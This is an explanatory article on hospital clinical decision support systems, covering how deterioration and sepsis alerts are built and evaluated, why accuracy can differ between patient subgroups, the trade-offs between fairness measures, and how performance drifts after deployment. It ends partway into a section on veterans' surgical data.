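# Clinical decision support systems: declining accuracy for patient subgroups and whether clinicians notice plausible errors

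## What do clinical decision support systems do, and what is their safety assumed to rest on?

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient to help the clinician make a decision. It may warn that a patient is likely to get worse, mark a suspicious area on a scan, suggest a diagnosis or draft a discharge summary. Developers have worked on such tools since the 1970s, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, but for a long time the tools worked poorly with hospitals' other computer systems. That changed when hospitals moved their patient files into electronic health records, because software could then use each patient's measurements and test results as they came in.

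Most American hospitals now use at least one such system. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed survey answers from 2,203 hospitals in 2025. Of these, 81% used AI in some form, and 70% used it to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness, 55% to help read medical images, 54% for "clinical decision support" (a separate category), and 34% to draft discharge summaries. One staff member answered for each hospital, and the percentages count hospitals that use a tool somewhere, not how many patients or decisions it affects.

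Use is also uneven. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found predictive AI inside the health record at 71% of hospitals in 2024, but at 86% of those belonging to a multi-hospital system and only 37% of independent ones. (For 2025 Richwine and colleagues give 57% for predictive AI inside the record, and 69% once tools outside it are included. How much of the drop from 71% to 57% is real is unclear, because they counted hospitals that answered "don't know" as non-users, while Chang and colleagues left such answers out.)

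### Four kinds of system

The simplest clinical decision support systems apply rules written by experts. One example is NEWS2, an early warning score that hospitals across NHS England use to monitor adult patients. Staff score each vital sign, such as pulse or breathing rate, by how far it is from normal, and a high enough total means they should respond. They can calculate the total without a computer. NEWS2 leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results, and it produces many false alarms, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*.

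A second kind computes a risk score from a patient's health record, using weights derived from past patients' records rather than chosen by a committee. One example is the Epic Deterioration Index, released in 2017 by Epic Systems, the largest American vendor of health record software. Hundreds of hospitals have adopted it.

Image readers take a scan or photograph and return a finding, such as that a CT scan probably shows a cancer. They are mostly neural networks, which learn from large collections of images, and they usually cannot give a reason that a radiologist could check. Hospitals tend to buy them from specialist firms. Richwine and colleagues report that 73% of hospitals that use AI for image reading get it solely from sources other than their record vendor.

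The newest systems are language models, which produce text such as chart summaries, replies to patients' messages and lists of possible diagnoses. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR, described in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record in ordinary language. One physician there credited it with finding a buried piece of information that helped a team reach a definitive cancer diagnosis. Some of this use probably doesn't appear in hospital surveys, since a doctor can consult a language model without any hospital project. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, nearly 40% of the 1,692 physicians polled said they used AI for summaries of research and standards of care.

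### One patient, one alert

Stanford Hospital's use of the Epic index is a good case for tracing how a score leads to a decision, because hospital staff published both the design and the results. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes the design.

Imagine a woman of 76 on a general medical ward with pneumonia. During the night a nurse records her pulse, breathing rate and oxygen level, and the laboratory returns her blood results. All of this goes into her record. Every 15 minutes the software takes the latest values of 31 such measures, gives each a weight, adds them up and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 100. (The method is logistic regression, a standard way of turning a weighted sum into a probability.)

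At two o'clock her score is 58, and the system sends no alert. At 2:15 it is 66, above the hospital's chosen threshold of 65, and the system alerts her nurse and physician. The alert gives a 1 in 5 chance that a flagged patient will need the rapid response team (emergency staff who come to the ward) or a transfer to intensive care within the next 6 to 18 hours. The designers withheld the score itself from the nurse and physician because the model did not separate patients well enough for a 75 to reliably indicate higher risk than a 66.

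The nurse and physician then examine the patient and judge whether the alert is right. They meet briefly to go through a checklist that covers the likely reason for her deterioration, whether her airway and intravenous access are secure, what should change in her care, and what they will do if she gets worse. They record their answers, but the process does not require them to change her treatment.

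*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this helped by comparing patients whose highest score fell just short of 65 with patients who just reached it. The two groups should be about equally ill, but only patients at 65 or above set off the alert, so a jump in outcomes at that point is probably due to the alert. Among 963 patients within seven points of the threshold, escalations (a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest) were 10.4 percentage points less frequent for those who set off the alert (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

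This is evidence of benefit, but it comes from one hospital and has a wide interval. Deaths did not fall significantly. Two of the three events in the main outcome are staff decisions, which an alert and a meeting can change without changing the course of the illness. The comparison covers the whole package, so it cannot separate the model's effect from the effect of a nurse and a doctor talking at the bedside.

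### How good is the alert?

Before the alert went live, Stanford's team tested the model on 6,232 hospital stays from January to May 2020. In 152 of them, or 2.4%, the patient had an unplanned transfer to intensive care or a rapid response call. Scaled to 1,000 patients and rounded, the results that Holdsworth and colleagues report for a threshold of 65 come to roughly this:

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
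|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| No alert | 19 | 956 | 975 |
| Total | 24 | 976 | 1,000 |

Three measures come straight from the table.

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags: 5 of 24, or about 20%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged: 956 of 976, or 98%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition: 5 of 25, or 20%.

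Accuracy, the share of all patients the system sorts correctly, is 96% here, but this means very little because software that never raised an alert would score 97.6%.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. If only 12 patients in 1,000 deteriorated, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 11% of alerts would be correct instead of 20%.

The threshold is the predicted risk above which the system raises an alert. Raising it produces fewer false alarms but misses more patients who deteriorate. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, measured this trade-off for the same Epic index on 362,926 stays at seven hospital campuses in the Yale New Haven system. The outcome was transfer to intensive care or death within 24 hours of a score. At a threshold of 41, sensitivity was 51% and positive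 predictive value was 6%, or about fifteen false alarms for each true one. Raising the threshold to 54 reduced this to about six false alarms for each true one, but sensitivity fell to 24%.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes a model's performance across all possible thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table contains 24 × 976 = 23,424 such pairs of patients, so with the AUC of 0.70 from Stanford's test, the model would rank about 16,400 of them correctly.

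A model can have a good AUC even when most of its alerts are wrong. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers the current version of Epic's model for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Across 227,091 stays in four US health systems, the model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, but its positive predictive value was low. A more elaborate model also doesn't necessarily have a better AUC. In Edelson and colleagues' comparison, NEWS, the predecessor of NEWS2, had an AUC of 0.829, while the Epic index had 0.808.

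A model is well calibrated when its predicted risks match observed rates, so about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk should have the outcome. Stanford's wording of "1 in 5" matches the 5 correct alerts out of 25. If a year later only 2 in 25 flagged patients deteriorated, the "1 in 5" on the clinician's screen would be false, even though the model might still rank patients as well as before, with the same AUC.

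### The two assumptions

A subgroup is a set of patients who share a characteristic, such as sex, race, age band, language, diagnosis, hospital site or the device that took their measurements. Automation bias is the tendency, despite contrary evidence, to follow automated advice or to assume that nothing is wrong because the system gave no alert.

The case for trusting a clinical decision support system with patients then comes down to this:

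1. The accuracy that someone measured before the system went into use persists afterwards, for every subgroup.
2. The clinician catches the errors that remain.

Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals and then offers them to many others, with or without local adjustment, so their accuracy may not persist. It does not report how its deterioration index performs by race, ethnicity, age or sex, according to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*. American regulators treat such software as a medical device, but Edelson and colleagues counted only two general early warning scores with clearance in 2024, and the Epic index was not one of them.

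Accuracy can differ widely between sites, even inside one organisation. The index's overall AUC at Yale New Haven was 0.808, but it ranged from 0.856 at one campus to 0.727 at the campus with the oldest patients. Accuracy may also change over time. Stanford's "1 in 5" came from patients in early 2020, and Gallo and colleagues followed the alert on the wards until November 2022. A nurse who read that figure in the final month had to trust that it still held.

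The assumption about clinicians has some solid support, because they have evidence that the software lacks. Much of what matters about a patient never enters the record, such as how she answers a question, how she walks or how her skin looks. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* notes that clinicians often recognise subtle signs of decline before early warning scores reflect them.

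Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when a sepsis alert appeared for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, according to Scientific American. Protocol called for intravenous fluids at once. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and realized that her kidneys could not clear the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. He refused to give it, even after the charge nurse told him to go ahead. A physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

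The story is one anecdote, and the hospital would not comment on the case. But it shows that avoiding harm depended on several things going right. Hart saw a sign that contradicted the standard response, knew what it meant, and was willing to defy an instruction, and someone with the authority to change the order was close enough to hear him. The alert may have been correct, since the patient could have had sepsis, but the response the protocol required was dangerous.

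Many errors come with no such sign. A language model generates text by predicting likely next words and does not check facts, so its mistakes read as smoothly as the rest. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, cites an evaluation of AI scribes, which turn recorded consultations into clinical notes. In that evaluation, the scribes introduced errors into 70% of notes. AHRQ warns that clinicians may over-trust polished output and concludes that keeping a human "in the loop" is not enough.

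Errors are even harder to catch when the system gives no alert. In the Stanford table, 19 of the 24 patients who deteriorated set off no alert, so clinicians had to notice the deterioration without a prompt. Measuring how often clinicians resist wrong advice requires experiments, and a randomised study that Edelson and colleagues cite found that clinicians were likely to follow an AI model even when it was biased.

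If one of the two assumptions fails, the other may not be enough to protect patients. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system is wrong for 10% of patients and clinicians catch 80% of the errors. Then 2% of patients are left with an uncorrected error. If the system's error rate rises to 25% for one subgroup and clinicians still catch 80% of the errors, 5% of that subgroup are left with an uncorrected error. To bring this back to 2%, clinicians would have to catch 92% of the errors, which means being more suspicious of the system with these patients in particular.

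They can do that only if they know which patients these are, and usually nobody tells them. The Stanford alert showed the same "1 in 5" figure for every patient it flagged. A clinician who has learned to trust the system from the large majority of patients, for whom it works well, will trust it just as much for the subgroup for whom it does not, and is then likely to catch fewer than four in five.

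## How can a system be accurate on average and poor for one group of patients?

Average accuracy can almost completely hide poor accuracy in a small group. Suppose a system sorts 90% of patients correctly in a group that makes up 95% of the hospital's patients, but only 60% in the remaining 5%. Its overall accuracy is 88.5%, which is unlikely to cause concern. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, call this "hidden stratification", and they regard some variation between subgroups as normal.

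A fairness gap is the difference between two subgroups on a chosen performance measure, such as sensitivity or AUC. Some gaps come from a fault in the data or the design and exist from the first day of use. Later changes at the hospital can widen these gaps or create new ones. Other gaps arise in systems that have no fault.

### Faults that exist on the first day

Training a model means adjusting its weights until the total error over the training patients is as small as possible. A subgroup that makes up 2% of those patients contributes only about 2% of the total error. If a measurement signals danger differently in that subgroup, learning the difference reduces the total error very little.

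*One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that uses data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict deaths in hospital. White patients made up 71% of the data and Black patients 9%, and the model was significantly less accurate for Black patients, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.89 for White patients. But the AUC was higher for two even smaller groups, at 0.91 for Asian patients (2% of the data) and 0.97 for Hispanic patients (3%). Estimates for such small groups are uncertain, and neither group's AUC differed significantly from that of White patients. Still, a group's share of the data seems to only partly explain how accurate the model is for that group.

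The obvious remedy is more data. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) reports experiments that added whole new sources of records to intensive care models. They showed no considerable trade-off between overall and subgroup accuracy, so a model can become more accurate for a small group without becoming much less accurate for others.

A model also needs an outcome to learn from, called the label, and this may measure the wrong thing. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. It predicted each patient's future health care costs and treated these as a measure of need. Because access to care is unequal, less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the algorithm scored Black patients too low. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*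 (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had on average 26% more chronic illnesses. Correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions, which cut the bias by 86% on one measure (84% according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*). *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) points out that the original model would have passed a conventional test, because cost is a reliable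 measure of how much care people use. However, the model was not meant to predict how much care people would use.

Even when the label is right, an input can be wrong more often for one group. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen from how much light passes through, but skin pigment also absorbs some of that light. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with direct measurements of arterial blood. Among readings of 92% to 96%, which look fairly safe, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients.

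A deterioration score that uses a falsely high oxygen reading will tend to come out too low. The bedside nurse, who should catch the error, is falsely reassured by the same reading. Similar errors can arise from causes other than skin colour. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product of muscle, and this works less well in frail people with little muscle. Roller and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why their model of kidney transplant failure did slightly worse in older patients (an AUC of 0.93, against 0.96 in younger ones).

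A system that reads medical images can go wrong by learning from something that merely accompanies a disease. A pneumothorax is a leak of air into the chest that can collapse a lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube to drain the air, and the tube is visible on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2020) reports that a neural network for detecting pneumothorax had an AUC of 0.94 for patients with a tube and 0.77 for patients without one. Patients without a tube are mostly those who haven't been treated yet, and they are the ones who need the detector.

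A system can be less accurate for patients with incomplete records. Roller and colleagues also tested a model that sorts emergency patients in Germany by urgency. It recognised 86% of the most urgent cases overall, but only 67% when the patient's age was missing. These figures are rough, because patients without a recorded age may differ in other ways and a manual check found that about 30% of the urgency labels were wrong. Matos and colleagues cite a study of the Epic deterioration index in which most groups had a higher AUC than the reference group. The exception was patients of unknown ethnicity, whose AUC was 7% lower.

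A model can also make errors when a patient's record is thin, even if no particular field is missing. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model whose predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These have little to do with strokes, but they identify people who see doctors often. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may get a low score simply because nothing has been recorded.

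### A gap without a fault

A hypothetical system with none of these problems gives every patient a risk score of either 2% or 20%, and both figures are exactly right in groups A and B. The alert threshold is 10%, so every patient who scores 20% triggers an alert. The groups have 1,000 patients each and differ only in that 400 patients in A score 20%, compared with 100 in B.

In group A, 80 of the 400 flagged patients (20%) have the condition. The system misses 12 more people with the condition, who make up 2% of the 600 patients it did not flag. The same calculation for group B gives 20 flagged patients with the condition and 18 missed ones.

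| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 92 | 38 |
| Flagged, with the condition | 80 | 20 |
| Flagged, without it | 320 | 80 |
| Not flagged, with the condition | 12 | 18 |
| Not flagged, without it | 588 | 882 |
| Positive predictive value | 80/400 = 20% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80/92 = 87% | 20/38 = 53% |
| Specificity | 588/908 = 65% | 882/962 = 92% |

An alert is equally reliable in both groups, since a flagged patient in either has a 1 in 5 chance of having the condition. But among patients who have the condition, the system finds nearly nine in ten in A and only about half in B. Patients without the condition are better off in B, where the chance of a needless alert, and perhaps a needless test, is 8% instead of 35%.

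Overall accuracy would mislead anyone worried about missed cases, because it is higher in B (90%) than in A (67%) even though the system misses a larger share of cases in B. The AUC would barely reflect that difference. With only two possible scores, it equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.76 in A and 0.72 in B.

Some developers set limits for such gaps. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) allows gaps of up to 0.05 in AUC and 10 percentage points in the share of missed cases. Groups A and B would pass on AUC but fail on missed cases, where they are 34 points apart. The framework's model, which predicts readmissions, met both limits across race, age, sex and insurance in a test on 62,285 hospital stays, so a large gap is not inevitable. But it performed poorly for every racial group, missing between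 37% and 41% of readmissions in each.

### Why the measures conflict

The two groups differ in how common the condition is: 9.2% in A and 3.8% in B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that connects this to the errors. If p is the share of a group with the condition and PPV is the positive predictive value, then:

false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

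The equation follows from counting. At a positive predictive value of 20%, there are four false alerts for every correct one. Group A has 80 correct alerts and therefore 320 false ones, so 35% of its 908 healthy people get a false alert. Suppose a better model also found 87% of the cases in B, and 20% of its alerts were still correct. It would raise 33 correct alerts and 132 false ones there, so 14% of B's 962 healthy people would get a false alert. The groups would have the same sensitivity but different false alarm rates. When p differs between groups, a system with equal positive predictive values cannot have both the same sensitivity and the same false alarm rate in each group, unless it makes no false alarms or finds no cases.

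Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, which needs no threshold. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the condition get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have it get the same average score in both groups.

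All three can hold at once only if the system predicts perfectly or the condition is equally common in both groups. They can nearly hold only if one of those cases is nearly true.

In the proof, let p be the share of a group that has the condition, x the average score of people with the condition, and y the average score of everyone else. Calibration means that the average score in the whole group equals p, so px + (1 − p)y = p. If x and y are the same in two groups with different values of p, the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, so everyone with the condition would have to score 100% and everyone else 0%. In the example, people with the condition score 17.7% on average in A and 11.5% in B.

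(With a wider range of scores, a calibrated system could happen to have equal error rates at one particular threshold. Its positive predictive values would then differ.)

Kleinberg and colleagues wrote partly in response to a controversy about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its critics showed that its error rates differed between Black and White defendants, while its defenders showed, also correctly, that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. The theorem covers any method of assigning risks, including a doctor's judgement, so replacing the software with a person does not remove the conflict between equal error rates and equal calibration.

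Hospital data show a similar pattern. Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, applied common readmission models to 10.6 million discharges in Maryland and Florida. In both states the models missed a larger share of readmissions among White patients and raised more false alarms among Black patients. Unplanned readmissions were more common among Black patients (12.8% against 11.1% in Maryland), so even a faultless model would tend to err in this direction. But calibration was also worse for Black patients, so the different readmission rates probably don't fully explain the errors. Wang and colleagues warn against taking such gaps at face value, because readmissions partly reflect how people use hospitals and what care they can get elsewhere.

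### Which measure should govern?

Matos and colleagues found 63 fairness metrics in 42 studies. (Their 2025 preprint, *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, reported 62 in 41 studies.) Only 19 of the 63 came from work on health care, and only one measures whether decisions improve.

They point out that more than half of the 63 metrics depend on a threshold, which developers often choose without a clinical reason. Few studies report confidence intervals, although subgroups are often small. Most examine one characteristic at a time, so they could miss a problem that affects older Black women in particular. Forty-eight of the metrics compare predictions with recorded outcomes, which assumes that the records are a fair standard. An algorithm that predicts cost can do well on such a metric if cost is also the recorded outcome.

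Matos and colleagues advise against several popular measures, including gaps in overall accuracy and "equalised odds", which combines sensitivity and the false alarm rate in a single test. They recommend comparing AUCs only alongside a measure of calibration. They also doubt that equal performance is the right aim, because a gap between AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 may have very different consequences from a gap between 0.70 and 0.60. They would rather set a minimum acceptable performance for every group.

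The case for equal sensitivity is that ill people in group B, including the 18 the system missed, are less likely to be flagged than equally ill people in group A. But raising group B's sensitivity to 87% by changing the alerts alone would mean finding 13 more cases among people who all have the same score of 2%. The hospital would have to flag about 650 of them at random, and only about 4% of alerts in group B would then be correct.

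Net benefit, the measure of decisions in Matos and colleagues' list, puts a value on that trade. It counts correct alerts and subtracts false ones, after multiplying the false ones by the odds at the threshold. A threshold of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, so a false alarm counts one ninth as much as a correct alert:

- Group A: 80 − 320/9 = 44 per 1,000 patients.
- Group B: 20 − 80/9 = 11 per 1,000 patients.
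- Group B with the extra alerts: 33 − 719/9 = −47 per 1,000 patients.

With no alerts, the net benefit is zero, so equalising sensitivity in this way would leave group B worse off than having no system, if 10% is the right threshold. Group B's lower net benefit under the original rule is not in itself a sign of unfairness, because a group with fewer cases has less to gain. Group B needs better information, such as a test that separates the 18 missed patients from the 882 healthy people who look just like them.

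A hospital could reasonably reject the weight of one ninth. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* treats the choice of metric as a policy choice, because the trade-offs in critical care triage differ from those in screening. Equal sensitivity may be worth many false alarms if each leads only to a cheap blood test, but probably isn't if each takes an intensive care bed from someone else.

### Should race be an input?

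People who want to remove race from clinical models argue that it is a social category and a poor stand-in for biology, and that including it can build past neglect into the models. Lung tests are a prominent example. Doctors used to compare Black patients' results with a lower norm, so a reading that counted as impaired in a White patient could count as healthy in a Black one. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that lung disease went undiagnosed disproportionately often in Black patients, and that an American Thoracic Society panel decided in 2023 against considering race and ethnicity when interpreting results. It also notes that algorithms can worsen disparities without using race explicitly, citing the cost algorithm as an example.

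The argument for keeping race, or another sensitive characteristic, as an input is that it improves calibration. If two groups have different risks at the same values of every other input, a model without that characteristic will give both groups an estimate in between, too high for one and too low for the other. Matos and colleagues describe a study of diabetes models built on data from 477,558 people in Britain, in which including ethnicity improved the net benefit for Asian and Black people. They also cite a model that predicts which glaucoma patients will need surgery. The gap between the sexes in how often it predicted surgery was 0.134 without sensitive characteristics and 0.038 with them.

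Two versions of UTICalc, a calculator for urinary infections in feverish children under two, allow a test of what removing race does in practice. Doctors use UTICalc to decide whether to take a urine sample with a catheter, which is uncomfortable, and then whether to start antibiotics. The 2018 version included whether the child was Black as an input. The 2022 version replaced this with earlier infections and how long the fever had lasted. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions.

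Sensitivity became significantly more equal between Black children and other children. Among 112 Black children, the new version recommended a catheter for 27 who would not have received that recommendation from the old one, and removed the recommendation for 7. Among 180 other children, it added the recommendation for 8 and removed it for 35. Yet when Anderson and colleagues valued the likely outcomes of these decisions on a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.950 for both versions.

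They conclude that more equal predictions did not produce fairer outcomes, which may be too strong. The estimated gap in outcomes between the two groups fell by more than half, from 0.015 to 0.007. The change was not statistically significant, but a comparison this small could easily miss a real improvement. The values come from estimated dollar costs, which may not reflect how bad a catheter or an untreated infection is for a child. The new version also added two questions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of removing race.

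Much of the disagreement is about whether the recorded outcomes are equally reliable for every group. If a group really has less of a disease, a model that doesn't account for this will recommend unnecessary tests for some people in that group. But if the records show less disease only because doctors tested that group less often, a model that includes race will keep recommending fewer tests for them, and it will appear well calibrated when checked against those same records.

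## How does accuracy for one group decline after deployment?

The gaps described so far exist on the day a hospital starts using a system. Afterwards, the hospital takes over clinics, buys new laboratory machines and adopts new treatments, while the model's weights stay the same until someone updates them. Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. It is the usual cause of performance drift, which is a change over time in a deployed model's accuracy or calibration.

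Fairness drift is a change over time in a fairness gap. It happens when performance changes more in one subgroup than in another. If that subgroup is small, average performance across all patients may hardly change.

### Three forms of dataset shift

Statisticians distinguish three forms:

- In covariate shift the mix of patients changes, but a patient with given inputs has the same risk as before.
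- In label shift the outcome becomes more or less common, but people who have it look the same in the data as they used to, and so do people who don't.
- In concept drift the same inputs come to mean something different.

A change after deployment can reduce a model's accuracy for one group of patients without affecting the others. One such change is in the mix of patients. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an urban hospital that acquires rural practices. The rural patients might tend to arrive later in their illness, with combinations of age, test results and symptoms that were rare in the training data. The model would have had few examples from which to learn what those combinations mean, so it would make larger errors for the rural patients, while its accuracy for the urban patients would stay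 the same.

*Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* cites a model for the course of rheumatoid arthritis whose AUC was 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital. If the two hospitals merged, this would become a gap between two patient groups in one organisation. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found, in hospital data, that among patients under 65 the data shift was greater in younger age groups, while sex made no significant difference.

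A change in the outcome rate can reduce accuracy for one group. In the earlier example, group B had 1,000 patients, of whom 38 had the condition, and 20 of its 100 alerts were correct. Suppose a vaccination programme reaches group B first and halves the number of cases to 19. People who still fall ill look as ill as before, so the system finds the same 53% of them, or 10 people. It also raises false alarms for the same 8.3% of everyone else, or 82 people. Only 10 of 92 alerts (11%) are now correct, while the figure for group A is still 20%. A patient in group B with a score of 20% now has a risk of about 11%.

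The gap in sensitivity between A and B has not changed. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that when outcome rates change within groups, some fairness measures stay exactly the same for an unchanged model, while others can drift. In this example, a hospital that compared only sensitivity and specificity would conclude that nothing had changed.

Concept drift often starts when a laboratory test changes. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Older troponin tests were positive almost only during a heart attack, but newer high-sensitivity tests can be positive in various other conditions. A model trained on the older tests would treat a faint trace of troponin as strong evidence of a heart attack. The extra false alarms would mainly affect people whose troponin is raised for other reasons, such as chronic kidney disease.

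*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* covers two hospitals that upgraded to high-sensitivity troponin tests in February 2015. Its monitoring detected no data shift at those hospitals, but it did detect shifts at another hospital when the number of BNP and D-dimer tests changed (doctors use these to look for heart failure and blood clots). A hospital that monitors only for new equipment could miss a change in how often doctors order an existing test.

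A new coding rule can have a similar effect without any change in patients or tests. When American hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international list of diagnosis codes, the recorded frequency of one in six diagnostic categories immediately rose or fell by more than 20%, according to an analysis of 18 million adults that Finlayson and colleagues cite. They also report that recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, effectively overnight, after new sepsis codes and payment categories took effect. If one hospital site adopts a rule before the others, or the rule redefines an illness that mostly affects one group, the model's inputs change meaning for those patients only.

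Treatments rarely reach everyone at the same time either. Statins lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks, and an English model of cardiovascular risk became miscalibrated over the years, most likely because more people took them. Suppose that doctors first prescribe such a drug to patients who come for regular check-ups. The model will then overestimate the risk of those patients and remain correct for people who seldom see a doctor. (If the system's own alerts prompt the treatment, they alter the outcome data as well, which complicates any later check.)

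In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) could not assume that changes in the six medical data sources they analysed took any single form, and they note that several forms can occur together. They also found that none of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning for health took time into account when evaluating a model.

### The sepsis alerts of spring 2020

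The best-known sudden shift involves an earlier version of Epic's sepsis model. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) mentions a sepsis model that produced 43% more alerts early in the pandemic and was temporarily taken out of use. The increase in alerts and the suspension differ in scope, although the description reads like one event at one hospital.

The 43% is the combined figure for alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, from *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021). The pause they describe was at one of those systems, the University of Michigan, in April 2020. Wong and colleagues note that the pause coincided with the increase in alerts, but they give no separate percentage for Michigan. Nurses there had reported a volume of alerts that felt untenable, according to the University of Michigan's *Study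 of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

Wong and colleagues compared the week starting three weeks before each hospital system's first COVID-19 case with the week starting three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634 because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

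Cancelled operations can explain only part of this. Even if none of the missing surgical patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would give a rate of 14%. The remaining increase, about 410 extra alerts a day, must come from patients who were sicker or whose illness the model was more likely to flag as sepsis.

Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the Michigan committee that switched the sepsis model off, call the alerts spurious and say the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. COVID-19 causes fever without a bacterial infection, so fever became weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis in patients with COVID-19. It presumably remained as strong a sign as before in other patients, such as those recovering from bowel surgery. On this account, accuracy declined mainly for patients with COVID-19.

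Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Many of the patients were severely ill, so the additional alerts may have been correct, though the paper notes that even correct alerts can overwhelm an understaffed ward. The episode shows that a model's alerts can surge within weeks, but only suggests that its accuracy fell. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with alerts generally rose at the larger ones and followed no consistent pattern at the smaller ones.

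*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) tested models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals that had no pandemic surge, using records from years after the training data. The models' AUCs did not change significantly. At the community hospital, however, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose every year, from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although sepsis was no more common in 2021 than in 2018. The rise began before the pandemic, and the researchers think longer patient records are a likely cause. At the other hospital, a specialist heart and diabetes centre with its own version of the model, the share stayed between 12% and 13%.

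Several of the researchers work for Dedalus, a software vendor, and they did not compare patient groups within each hospital. Still, their results illustrate how the AUC can stay stable while false alarms rise steadily, as happened at one site.

Gradual change like this can add up. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, about 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had with patients from the earlier period.

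### Ten years of surgery in veterans' hospitals

Davis and colleagues directly tested whether such changes affect groups differently, using 1,739,666 surgical cases from US veterans' hospitals between 2013 and 2023. They trained a separate random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each of death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The inputs followed those of an established surgical risk calculator and did not include race or ethnicity.

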